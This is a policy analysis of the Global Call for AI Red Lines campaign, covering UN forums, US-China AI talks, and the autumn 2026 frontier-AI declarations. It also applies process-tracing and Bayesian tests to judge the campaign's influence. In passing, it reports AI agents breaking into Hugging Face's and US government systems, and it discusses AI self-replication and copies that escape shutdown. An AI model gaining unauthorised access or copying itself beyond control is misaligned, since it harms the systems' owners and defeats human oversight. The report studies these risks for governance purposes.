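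NGOs also need to plan ahead if they want to speak. For the Geneva meeting, the United Nations asked them to nominate senior representatives and closed applications more than five weeks beforehand. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead it, so their missions are the ones to visit this winter.

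### Scoring the Global Call's route

The organisers published their route to a treaty on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, with each step preparing the next.

| Step | What the organisers hoped for | What had happened by 5 December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi summit, February | Governments endorse initial red lines | 86 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, mostly on access to AI | Missed |
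| Brief by the Scientific Panel | Scientific consensus on verifiable red lines | A general report in July and a warning in September, with no sign of a brief on red lines | Missed so far |
| Geneva Dialogue, July | An outcome document that defines red lines | A co-chairs' summary with no red lines among its four areas of convergence | Missed, though Guterres raised the subject |
| General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement, by the end of 2026 | An invitation to negotiate, or the start of talks | A committee vote urging negotiations on autonomous weapons, and nothing comparable on the other lines | Partly met, for one line in ten |

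Timing was part of the problem. The organisers wanted the Delhi summit to build on the Panel's brief, but the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in the same month as the summit, which left them too little time to agree on a text. Governments therefore arrived in Delhi with no draft on red lines from the Panel, and they were unlikely to write one at a summit whose host wanted to talk about development. Global Partners Digital warned afterwards that AI governance was "drifting into a void", and went to Geneva to ask for red lines there.

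In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists the same four. Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, under which no company would allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. That is a red line, although it is addressed to companies.

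The co-chairs' text is much milder. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance - Co-Chairs’ Summary* reproduces their four areas of convergence, which are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. On children, the co-chairs wrote that protection from AI-related harms "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", but a government can consider protection without acting on it. The points of convergence are also the co-chairs' own observations, so a campaigner cannot quote them to a minister as that minister's promise. In April, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* had reported hopes of tangible outcomes.

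On 5 December, 26 days remained for the last step, but the only general text on AI governance known to be heading for a vote would not complete it. Russia introduced the draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 in late November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and no vote had been reported by the 5th. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue, but published accounts of it mention no prohibitions.

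The vote still shows how a UN text on AI can lose the governments a campaign most needs. Norway voted against it, although two months earlier it had helped lead the leaders' call for control of frontier AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft would influence a separate UN process before any real discussion. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and that list of sponsors probably put some governments off.

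Zambia abstained for a different reason. Its delegate pointed out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but wanted others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly had created both bodies by consensus fifteen months before, but in November the draft got only 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, too few to pass if the Assembly treated it as an important question. A campaign that wants its own resolution should find sponsors in several regions, and probably some travel money, before it shows anyone the text.

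### The General Assembly week of September 2026

Speakers in the Assembly's opening week put much more emphasis on danger than the committee had in its text. On Monday 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. When the UN announced the July report, it had said only that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. "Unravelling" suggests that existing protections were also failing.

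In his farewell address on Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls, according to Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for such controls. Pacing is a softer demand than a red line because it concerns how quickly developers proceed and does not permanently rule out building anything. It was also close to Amodei's request ten days earlier, which may have made it easier for governments to accept and less likely to burden companies much. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, the same day as the Global Call's deadline, so the campaign is about to lose its most senior ally in the UN.

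In the same debate, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025, two days after the Global Call's launch, that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States then voted against the Panel's members in February. The campaign's website nevertheless lists Vice President Vance among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails". That is very hard to reconcile with his 2025 speech in Paris, which warned governments against excessive regulation of AI.

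American officials have been less hostile to texts and talks that give no institution authority over American companies. They endorsed the voluntary Delhi declaration. Trump's government also agreed to a dialogue on AI with China in the same month that he turned down a global scheme.

### Washington and Beijing

The most useful agreement on AI between the United States and China is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The agreement is about one sentence long, creates no legal obligation and cannot be verified, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so any diplomat can quote it back to them.

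Campaigners should accurately quote what the American and Chinese presidents agreed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website describes a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" as a principle the two countries have already agreed on, but the presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" in that headline is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the dialogue is not specifically about machines that outperform humans.

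An incident channel could help to produce a limit, because the two sides will have to decide what counts as an incident. If they agree to report an AI system that has copied itself onto foreign computers, they will have taken a step towards defining self-replication. But such a channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

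The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (both in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

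If Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But "involved" is a weak word, since it covers a soldier who presses a button when prompted by a machine. Without a published text, neither government has to explain what it meant, and either can later deny that it agreed. The most valuable thing a campaign could get here is for both governments to publish the same sentence on what they agreed. Campaigners in the United States could ask members of Congress to request the American version in writing.

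### What unofficial talks can add

NGOs are not party to these talks, but their experts can take part in unofficial Track II dialogue. There, a specialist can suggest wording that a diplomat could not propose without seeming to concede something. If the other side dislikes it, this does not weaken anyone's position in the official negotiations. The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 are the obvious text to start from.

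Unofficial talks can also settle technical arguments that officials use as reasons to wait. For years, American opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that nobody could verify one inside the Soviet Union. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The two governments had no such arrangement at the time. The project made it much harder to argue that the Soviets would never let foreign monitors in, though it did not produce a treaty by itself.

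An equivalent for AI might be for American and Chinese researchers to run the same self-replication tests separately on a model that anyone can download, then compare the scores. Neither country would reveal anything about its best models. If the results differed, the researchers would learn that the test was not ready for a treaty before inspectors had to rely on it.

These talks have limits. Chinese participants usually need at least tacit official approval, while the Americans may have no access to an administration that distrusts them. An agreement among people who already know and like each other can look like more progress than it is. Organisers should ask participants whom they will brief at home, and when.

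### All states, a few, or two

One argument for a universal forum is that other forums leave out most states. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven. Another argument is that a dangerous developer can't avoid a rule that covers every state by moving to another country. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the Dialogue to build up to common rules in a planned sequence anchored in the UN.

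China also wants rules centred on the UN, as it said in October in the Xiong'an Vision. Mills thinks Beijing is exploiting the gap in representation. He may be right, but the gap is real, and Western governments could close it themselves. In practice, China might stop favouring the UN if a text constrained Chinese developers. In universal forums, somebody can usually block a binding decision, and the decisions nobody can block are only recommendations.

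A small group of countries can avoid a veto by outsiders but risks having little influence over them, as with the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A group can reduce that risk if it controls something outsiders need. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to write rules against money laundering. It has only about forty members, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks become wary of doing business there. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards. A group of countries with large markets could similarly list AI developers that refuse inspection. The comparison makes this idea look somewhat stronger than it is, because the United States was in the task force from the start and most international payments are in dollars.

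The argument for starting with Washington and Beijing rests mainly on their countries' share of computing power. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If these two agreed to a limit, it would immediately cover most of the danger. Something similar happened in July 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred other states had signed by the end of the year.

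China and France had no part in those talks and refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in the open air fifteen months later. States left out of a bargain between powerful countries may feel free to ignore it, and the powerful countries may write themselves exemptions that nobody else is there to challenge. An agreement between two presidents could also end when either leaves office.

A campaign can press for different limits in different forums, though the Global Call makes the choice harder than it needs to be by treating its ten examples as a package. The nuclear powers are the ones to press for limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions, starting from the Lima sentence. Limits on self-replication also need agreement from the United States and China first, because their developers are closest to it. The General Assembly and the UN's human rights bodies are better places to press for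 limits on mass surveillance, because both governments value their surveillance powers and would have good reason to leave the subject out of a bilateral deal. The G7 has already started on child abuse images, and the remaining work is to persuade other countries to copy its measures into their laws.

### When to change forum

A demand blocked in one forum can succeed in another. In March 2013 a UN conference had a finished treaty on the arms trade, but the conference decided by consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block it. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with Russia and China abstaining. The move worked because the text was complete and the General Assembly decided by majority. It also helped that the United States, the largest arms exporter, voted in favour.

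Campaigners for red lines on frontier AI have no finished text, so a majority vote would not help them in the same way. A draft exists for autonomous weapons, and the deadlock in Geneva looks much more like the one in 2013. Moving those talks to a forum that decides by majority vote would be easier to justify, even without the United States and Russia.

Governments can also use the choice of forum to avoid a commitment. In the committee session that approved Russia's AI draft, the United States also objected to a text on trade, arguing that such discussions belonged in other forums, including the World Trade Organization (WTO). Yet the United States has disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking the appointment of judges since 2017. Such an objection can reflect a sincere view about expertise, but a government risks no commitment by deferring to a forum that cannot act.

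AI now has enough forums for a government to deflect a demand from one to another for years. A minister in Delhi could say that limits are a matter for the UN. At the UN, a delegate to the Dialogue could say that it only holds discussions and that everyone should wait for the scientists, who are not allowed to prescribe policy. All of these statements would be correct. Each new forum also strains the staff of a small NGO or a small country's mission more than that of a great power, so the side that wants a decision usually tires first.

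When a government says that a forum is the wrong place for a demand, the campaigner can ask which forum it would prefer, what sentence it would support there, and by what date. A government that is serious about the other forum will have at least a rough answer, and the campaigner can then take the sentence there. If the government cannot answer, it is better to count that as a refusal than to travel to another meeting.

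## Judging whether a campaign changed what states do

When a government starts to repeat a campaign's demand, the organisers need to find out whether it would have done so anyway. In autumn 2026, governments published two texts on frontier AI that overlap with campaigners' demands. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and several governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November. Both followed a year of work by the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

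### Five levels of effect

Keck and Sikkink distinguish five kinds of influence a network can have on states. The examples here apply them to the red line on self-replication.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Governments discuss the subject | A minister raises AI that copies itself at a summit |
| Words | Governments take a new position | A president says that no AI system should copy itself without permission |
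| Procedure | Governments change who decides, or how | An international body starts to collect reports of AI systems copying themselves |
| Policy | Governments adopt a rule | A parliament forbids the release of models that copy themselves unprompted |
| Behaviour | Governments or companies act differently | A regulator blocks a model that its developer would otherwise have released |

One level does not automatically lead to the next. UNESCO's members declared their opposition to mass surveillance in 2021 but continued to practice it. The order can also vary, since the United States nearly stopped using landmines without joining the treaty banning them.

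The Global Call's organisers can't claim to have put AI on the UN's agenda, because the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue four weeks before the launch. They have a better claim to have spread the term "red lines", which Guterres and Türk both used in 2026. But European digital rights groups were already asking for AI red lines in January 2021, and the scientists in Beijing used the term in 2024. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website mentions a more specific sign of influence, a working group on international AI red lines in a UNESCO network. But its members are NGOs and academics, so it doesn't show that any state has changed its position.

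### Why "afterwards" does not mean "because"

A single event can prompt both campaigners and governments to act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, ministers had reason to worry even if they had received no open letter. Campaigners also launch campaigns when governments are already about to discuss a subject, so some government action is likely soon afterwards. Officials who agree to meet campaigners tend to be those who already partly agree with them.

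Judging a campaign's effect also requires specifying what it is supposed to have caused. A text might not have existed without the campaign, or the campaign might have brought it forward by six months or added one clause. If either of two campaigns would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary, but it would be odd to say that they had no effect. For the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, one claim precise enough to test is that the two leaders would not have launched it in September 2026 without the Global Call.

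### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing means testing a claim about what caused an event by looking for the evidence that each step from cause to event would have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera coined the usual names for two of its tests.

A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to prove it. A suspect who was abroad on the night of a burglary can be ruled out, for example, but being in town doesn't prove guilt. The claim that the Global Call influenced a text survives only if the drafters knew of the campaign before they wrote, someone the campaign had reached could influence the wording, and the text contains something the campaign had asked for.

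In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, finding the evidence strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it barely weakens the claim, because a campaign's influence usually leaves no such evidence. The evidence might be an early draft with an organiser's paragraph pasted into it, or an official's email explaining where a clause came from. A drafter's testimony is almost as strong, especially if the drafter gains nothing by sharing the credit.

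Evaluators have to put rival explanations through the same tests. They often collect all the evidence consistent with the campaign having worked, without asking whether it fits another explanation equally well.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Suppose an outsider begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the campaign was necessary, which is odds of 30 to 70. Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should change this:

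new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the campaign was necessary ÷ chance of it if not)

The outsider starts with odds of 30 to 70 that the campaign was necessary. Suppose the outsider finds phrases that the campaign and the government text share, and judges them twice as likely to appear if the campaign was necessary than if it was not. The odds rise to 60 to 70, a probability of 46 per cent. If the outsider instead finds a drafter who credits the campaign, and judges such testimony ten times as likely if the campaign was necessary, the odds rise to 300 to 70, or 81 per cent.

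Multiplying two by ten to combine the two pieces of evidence, which gives 90 per cent, is correct only if they are independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether the campaign was necessary, learning about the phrases would not change how likely the testimony was. The two are rarely independent. The drafter who gives the interview may be the person who copied the phrases, or may remember the campaign only because the interviewer pointed out the phrases. In the extreme case, the phrases add nothing to the testimony, and the answer stays at 81 per cent.

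The same rule shows how much a failed search should lower the estimate. If shared phrases would appear 60 per cent of the time when the campaign was necessary and 30 per cent of the time when it was not, finding none lowers the estimate from 30 to about 20 per cent. Drafters seldom talk in either case, so their silence matters less. If they would credit the campaign 10 per cent of the time when it was necessary and 1 per cent when it was not, their silence lowers the estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent. All these inputs are invented, and two honest people could choose quite different ones, but stating them would at least show where they disagree.

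### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The text that the President of Finland published contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to do their job. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

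The words "red lines" do not appear in the text. Crossing a threshold under this text leads to a meeting, whereas a red line would stop the developer at the threshold. The leaders cite recent incidents and warnings from "leading scientists and executives" as reasons for acting now.

Counts of the signatories range from 20 to 22. The launch release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 20 countries, while Aguirre wrote of 22, probably counting signatures. The text stayed open to other leaders, so a late signature could also explain part of the difference.

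Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Of the two largest AI powers, only the United States opposed global controls in principle, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, described his motives five days before the launch. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he found it very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with foreign colleagues about how to respond. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson,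 Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message. Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

Støre's interview is close to conclusive evidence for a rival cause, the company warnings. Its weakness is that a prime minister who wants to be taken seriously has good reason to mention Sam Altman and no reason to mention a non-profit in Paris. But the Finnish release also refers to warnings by researchers and company heads, and neither the release nor the interview mentions the Global Call.

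The Global Call easily passes the first test, since it had been public for a year. Contact is less certain. A Finnish minister spoke at the same New York event as two of the campaign's lead organisers in September 2025. Former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland shared the UN stage with Maria Ressa on the day of the launch, and Støre once worked for Brundtland, both in Oslo and at the World Health Organization. The Norwegian connection is worth following up, but a researcher could easily read too much into it, because Brundtland is not among the people profiled on the campaign's website and former colleagues do not necessarily discuss AI.

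The text itself shows little evidence of the campaign's influence. Both documents include "thresholds", "verification" and the idea of an international body (which is on the campaign's website, though not in its letter), but all three were already in circulation. Governments discussed thresholds in Seoul in 2024. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority to inspect projects above a capability threshold, and Guterres endorsed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that year, as CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* points out. An outright prohibition, the one idea that would have pointed to the Global Call, is missing.

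The Global Call may have influenced Støre indirectly, through AI workers. He gave his interview after more than a thousand of them had signed an appeal to slow development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories of such a letter, and both had signed the Global Call. Signing the Call may have made them more willing to sign the letter. But both men work on frontier models every day and had little need to learn from a campaign what was coming.

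Drafting seems to have taken days rather than months, since Støre was still asking colleagues how to respond on 16 September. Officials in a hurry usually borrow from papers they already have, which could include one from a campaigner. Norway publishes a searchable register of official correspondence, and both countries have freedom-of-information laws. A request for the drafts would be easy to make, but it might not cover the leaders' text messages.

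### The rival causes

The company warnings fit the timing best. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing nine days before the launch, and his main rivals quickly endorsed it. The warnings also fit what the 22 leaders asked for. In *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation by July, and that all three plans included independent testing and an American-led standards body. Except for American leadership, these proposals are closer to the leaders' request than the Global Call's prohibitions are.

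The summer's security incidents clearly mattered too, because the leaders cite AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. But the leaders' text came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents probably made the September warnings believable rather than prompting action on their own. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed on 26 September that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. That disclosure could have influenced the Paris Declaration, but not the leaders' text, which was published five days before it.

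Public opinion is a weaker explanation. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports a survey in which large majorities across the French political spectrum supported international red lines, mandatory audits and incident reporting. But the French government was not among the September signatories, and general unease about AI cannot explain why leaders acted that week. That unease may have reassured them that voters would not punish them for acting.

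National interest probably did more to bring in governments that had no campaign at home. In June, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to suspend them for all customers. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes an analyst on how vulnerable this left other countries. Carney responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". At the G7 meeting that month, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested that common standards could help secure continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). A government could therefore support testing and standards simply to avoid being cut off again.

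Carney's own proposal can be traced to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that he compared the standards forum to the board. By September he was proposing a "technology stability" body, a name much closer to the board's than to anything in the Global Call.

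The warnings seem to have prompted states to act, with the incidents confirming the warnings and access to models giving states another reason to join. The Global Call may have helped familiarize officials with the subject. An initial estimate of 30 per cent that the campaign changed what states did should now be lower, though a drafter's account could still reverse that.

### The Paris Declaration

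The Canadian and Dutch governments published versions of the Paris declaration with different signatories and wording. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society organisations. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch version adds "verification". Somebody presumably asked for that word. An evaluator should find out who before crediting campaigners, since OpenAI had also been asking for ways to verify compliance.

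Signatories promise, without setting a deadline, to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository, exchange information on serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If they keep these promises, the effect will reach the level of procedure. The United States and China signed neither this text nor the September one, but France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the first, signed the second.

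The declaration lists five forerunners: the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the companies' commitments in Seoul, the G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Global Call is not among them. The omission is weaker evidence against the Global Call's influence than it seems, because all five came out of government-led meetings or initiatives, and diplomats rarely credit a private letter, even one they have used.

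Yoshua Bengio and The Future Society's founder, Nicolas Miailhe, signed the Global Call and later the Canadian version. CeSIA is based in Paris and treats influence on the G7 as part of its French work, according to Segerie's CV. Since France also held the G7 presidency, the campaign had better access here than in Oslo. But Bengio and Miailhe signed the Canadian version for other organisations, LawZero and AI Safety Connect, and having access does not show that anyone used it to ask for red lines.

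In one clause that comes close to a red line, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. The Global Call's website gives the similar example of prohibiting systems that nobody can immediately terminate once people lose control of them. But the phrase "within their control" excludes a copy that has escaped to somebody else's computer, which is the case the red line exists for. The idea was also not new, since Scott Wiener's Californian bill of 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

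There is much better evidence that one government text, the September call, influenced the other, the Paris text. The Paris signatories credit the September call by name, and five of the nine governments had supported it. Campaigners who can show they helped a little with the September call could therefore claim a small share of the credit for the Paris text.

### Scientists and the ABM Treaty

The best-studied case of experts changing arms policy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against each other's nuclear missiles. American scientists and strategists made the counterintuitive argument that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. They also argued that in a crisis, the side with the shield might be tempted to strike first, hoping to stop the missiles fired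 in return.

At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann put this argument to Soviet colleagues, who mostly disagreed. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when he met President Johnson in June 1967. A year later the Soviet government agreed to talks that would include missile defences, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the treaty.

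Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that American arms control experts worked out the idea, persuaded their own government, then helped spread it to the Soviet side. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which drew on interviews and newly available Soviet material, found that Soviet scientists who met Americans at Pugwash and in a smaller study group had access to Soviet leaders and took the argument to them. Few people could reach the leaders of such a centralised state, but an idea that did reach them could become policy quickly.

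Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders had more pressing reasons to limit missile defences. Their own system around Moscow was expensive and worked badly. The Americans decided to build one too in 1967, and in 1969 the Senate let a revised version go ahead by a single vote. A treaty would stop a race that the Soviet Union was likely to lose. Soviet scientists could also see the case for limits by themselves. In a secret letter in July 1967, Andrei Sakharov, who worked in a closed weapons laboratory, urged the leadership to accept them.

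Both explanations pass their hoop tests. Soviet scientists had the necessary access and had heard the argument years before the policy changed, and the change came just after the American decision to build. Most plausibly, the American programme made Soviet leaders want a way out, and the scientists had already described one. Neither would necessarily have been enough alone, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the surviving records.

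The scientists had also worked for much longer than the Global Call has. The treaty came eight years after the paper in Udaipur, and historians could examine how it happened only after another two decades and the end of the Soviet Union. A judgement in December 2026 on a campaign that started in September 2025 must be provisional, but the Global Call's organisers set their own deadline, and it is fair to hold them to it.

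### What the campaign claims for itself

The organisers' main evidence of progress is their contact with diplomats and their six workshops. A campaign can increase such activities simply by spending more. On the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, the organisers say that seven countries were among those represented at the workshops: Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan and Singapore. An outsider can compare these with the governments that supported the September call.

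| Group of countries | Workshop countries that signed | Other countries that signed |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 3 of 7 (43%) | 17 of 186 (9%) |
| The 28 countries at the Bletchley summit in 2023 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The workshops' large apparent advantage in the first row disappears in the second, which compares only countries that took part in the first AI summit. The organisers invited countries that already took an interest in AI, and such countries were more likely to sign anyway. With so few cases, this doesn't prove that the workshops had no effect, and the organisers may have met officials from some of the other 22 countries without naming them. Neither Norway nor Finland, which started the September call, is on the list of seven.

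The website also lists political support under the question of what has happened since the launch. One of the leaders it names is Pope Francis, who asked for a binding treaty on AI in 2023 and died in April 2025, five months before the launch. The campaign cannot have won his support, so the claim fails a simple hoop test.

Other claims of influence depend on resemblance. CeSIA wrote that a statement by 145 professors in Germany "echoed" the Global Call, because it asked for binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. The professors may well have had the Global Call in mind, but they could equally have taken the phrase "red lines" from the scientists in Beijing or from fifteen years of German debate about technology policy. Somebody would have to ask them to find out.

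Segerie makes a more useful claim, that recommendations to the European Union appeared verbatim in the final draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The claim concerns European rules for companies, not an international red line, but anyone with the dated submission and the successive drafts could check it. If a sentence in the code appeared earlier in the submission and nowhere else before that, this is almost conclusive evidence that it came from the submission. CeSIA would help its own case by publishing the two texts side by side.

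Organisers need successes to show donors, which encourages them to claim too much. But an official who used a campaigner's wording may not want anyone to know, so some of the best evidence has to stay private. A sensible compromise is to keep a dated log of each request, the official's answer and the text before and after, and let an outside evaluator read it in confidence. The log should include the governments that refused. It should also record what the organisers expected each government to do before meeting it, because after a success almost everyone remembers having doubted it would happen.

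### When a campaign does harm

A campaign can also make a strong rule less likely. The usual worry is that a government signs something weak, tells voters it has acted and feels less pressure to do more. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he conceded that it was a fair question but said the government had little choice except to use every diplomatic means available (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

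On 29 September, AI executives and President Trump signed a White House commitment that companies can now cite when someone proposes a law. According to Görgen, it was "morally binding", left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Nobody has shown that civil society campaigns brought it about, but a document of this kind satisfies general demands for "guardrails" much more easily than a demand for a specific prohibition.

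Weak texts have sometimes led to strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemicals. Two years later, after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, the same governments used it as the framework for the Montreal Protocol. The 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons have not yet led to a treaty. It is hard to predict from a weak text whether a stronger one will follow. It helps if governments must meet again by a fixed date, but neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration requires that.

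So far the most committed signatories have kept up their efforts. On the day of the Paris Declaration, Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported that Norway would make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nine days after signing in Paris, Carney was still calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to the headline of Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

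But these governments were the least likely to lose interest. If the declarations have relieved pressure anywhere, it will be among the quieter signatories, and the sign would be an official citing the declaration as a reason to wait. Campaigners can make that argument harder to use by immediately pointing out what is still missing. For example, three days after the September call, Aguirre welcomed the leaders' concern and then listed measures that each country could enforce by itself.
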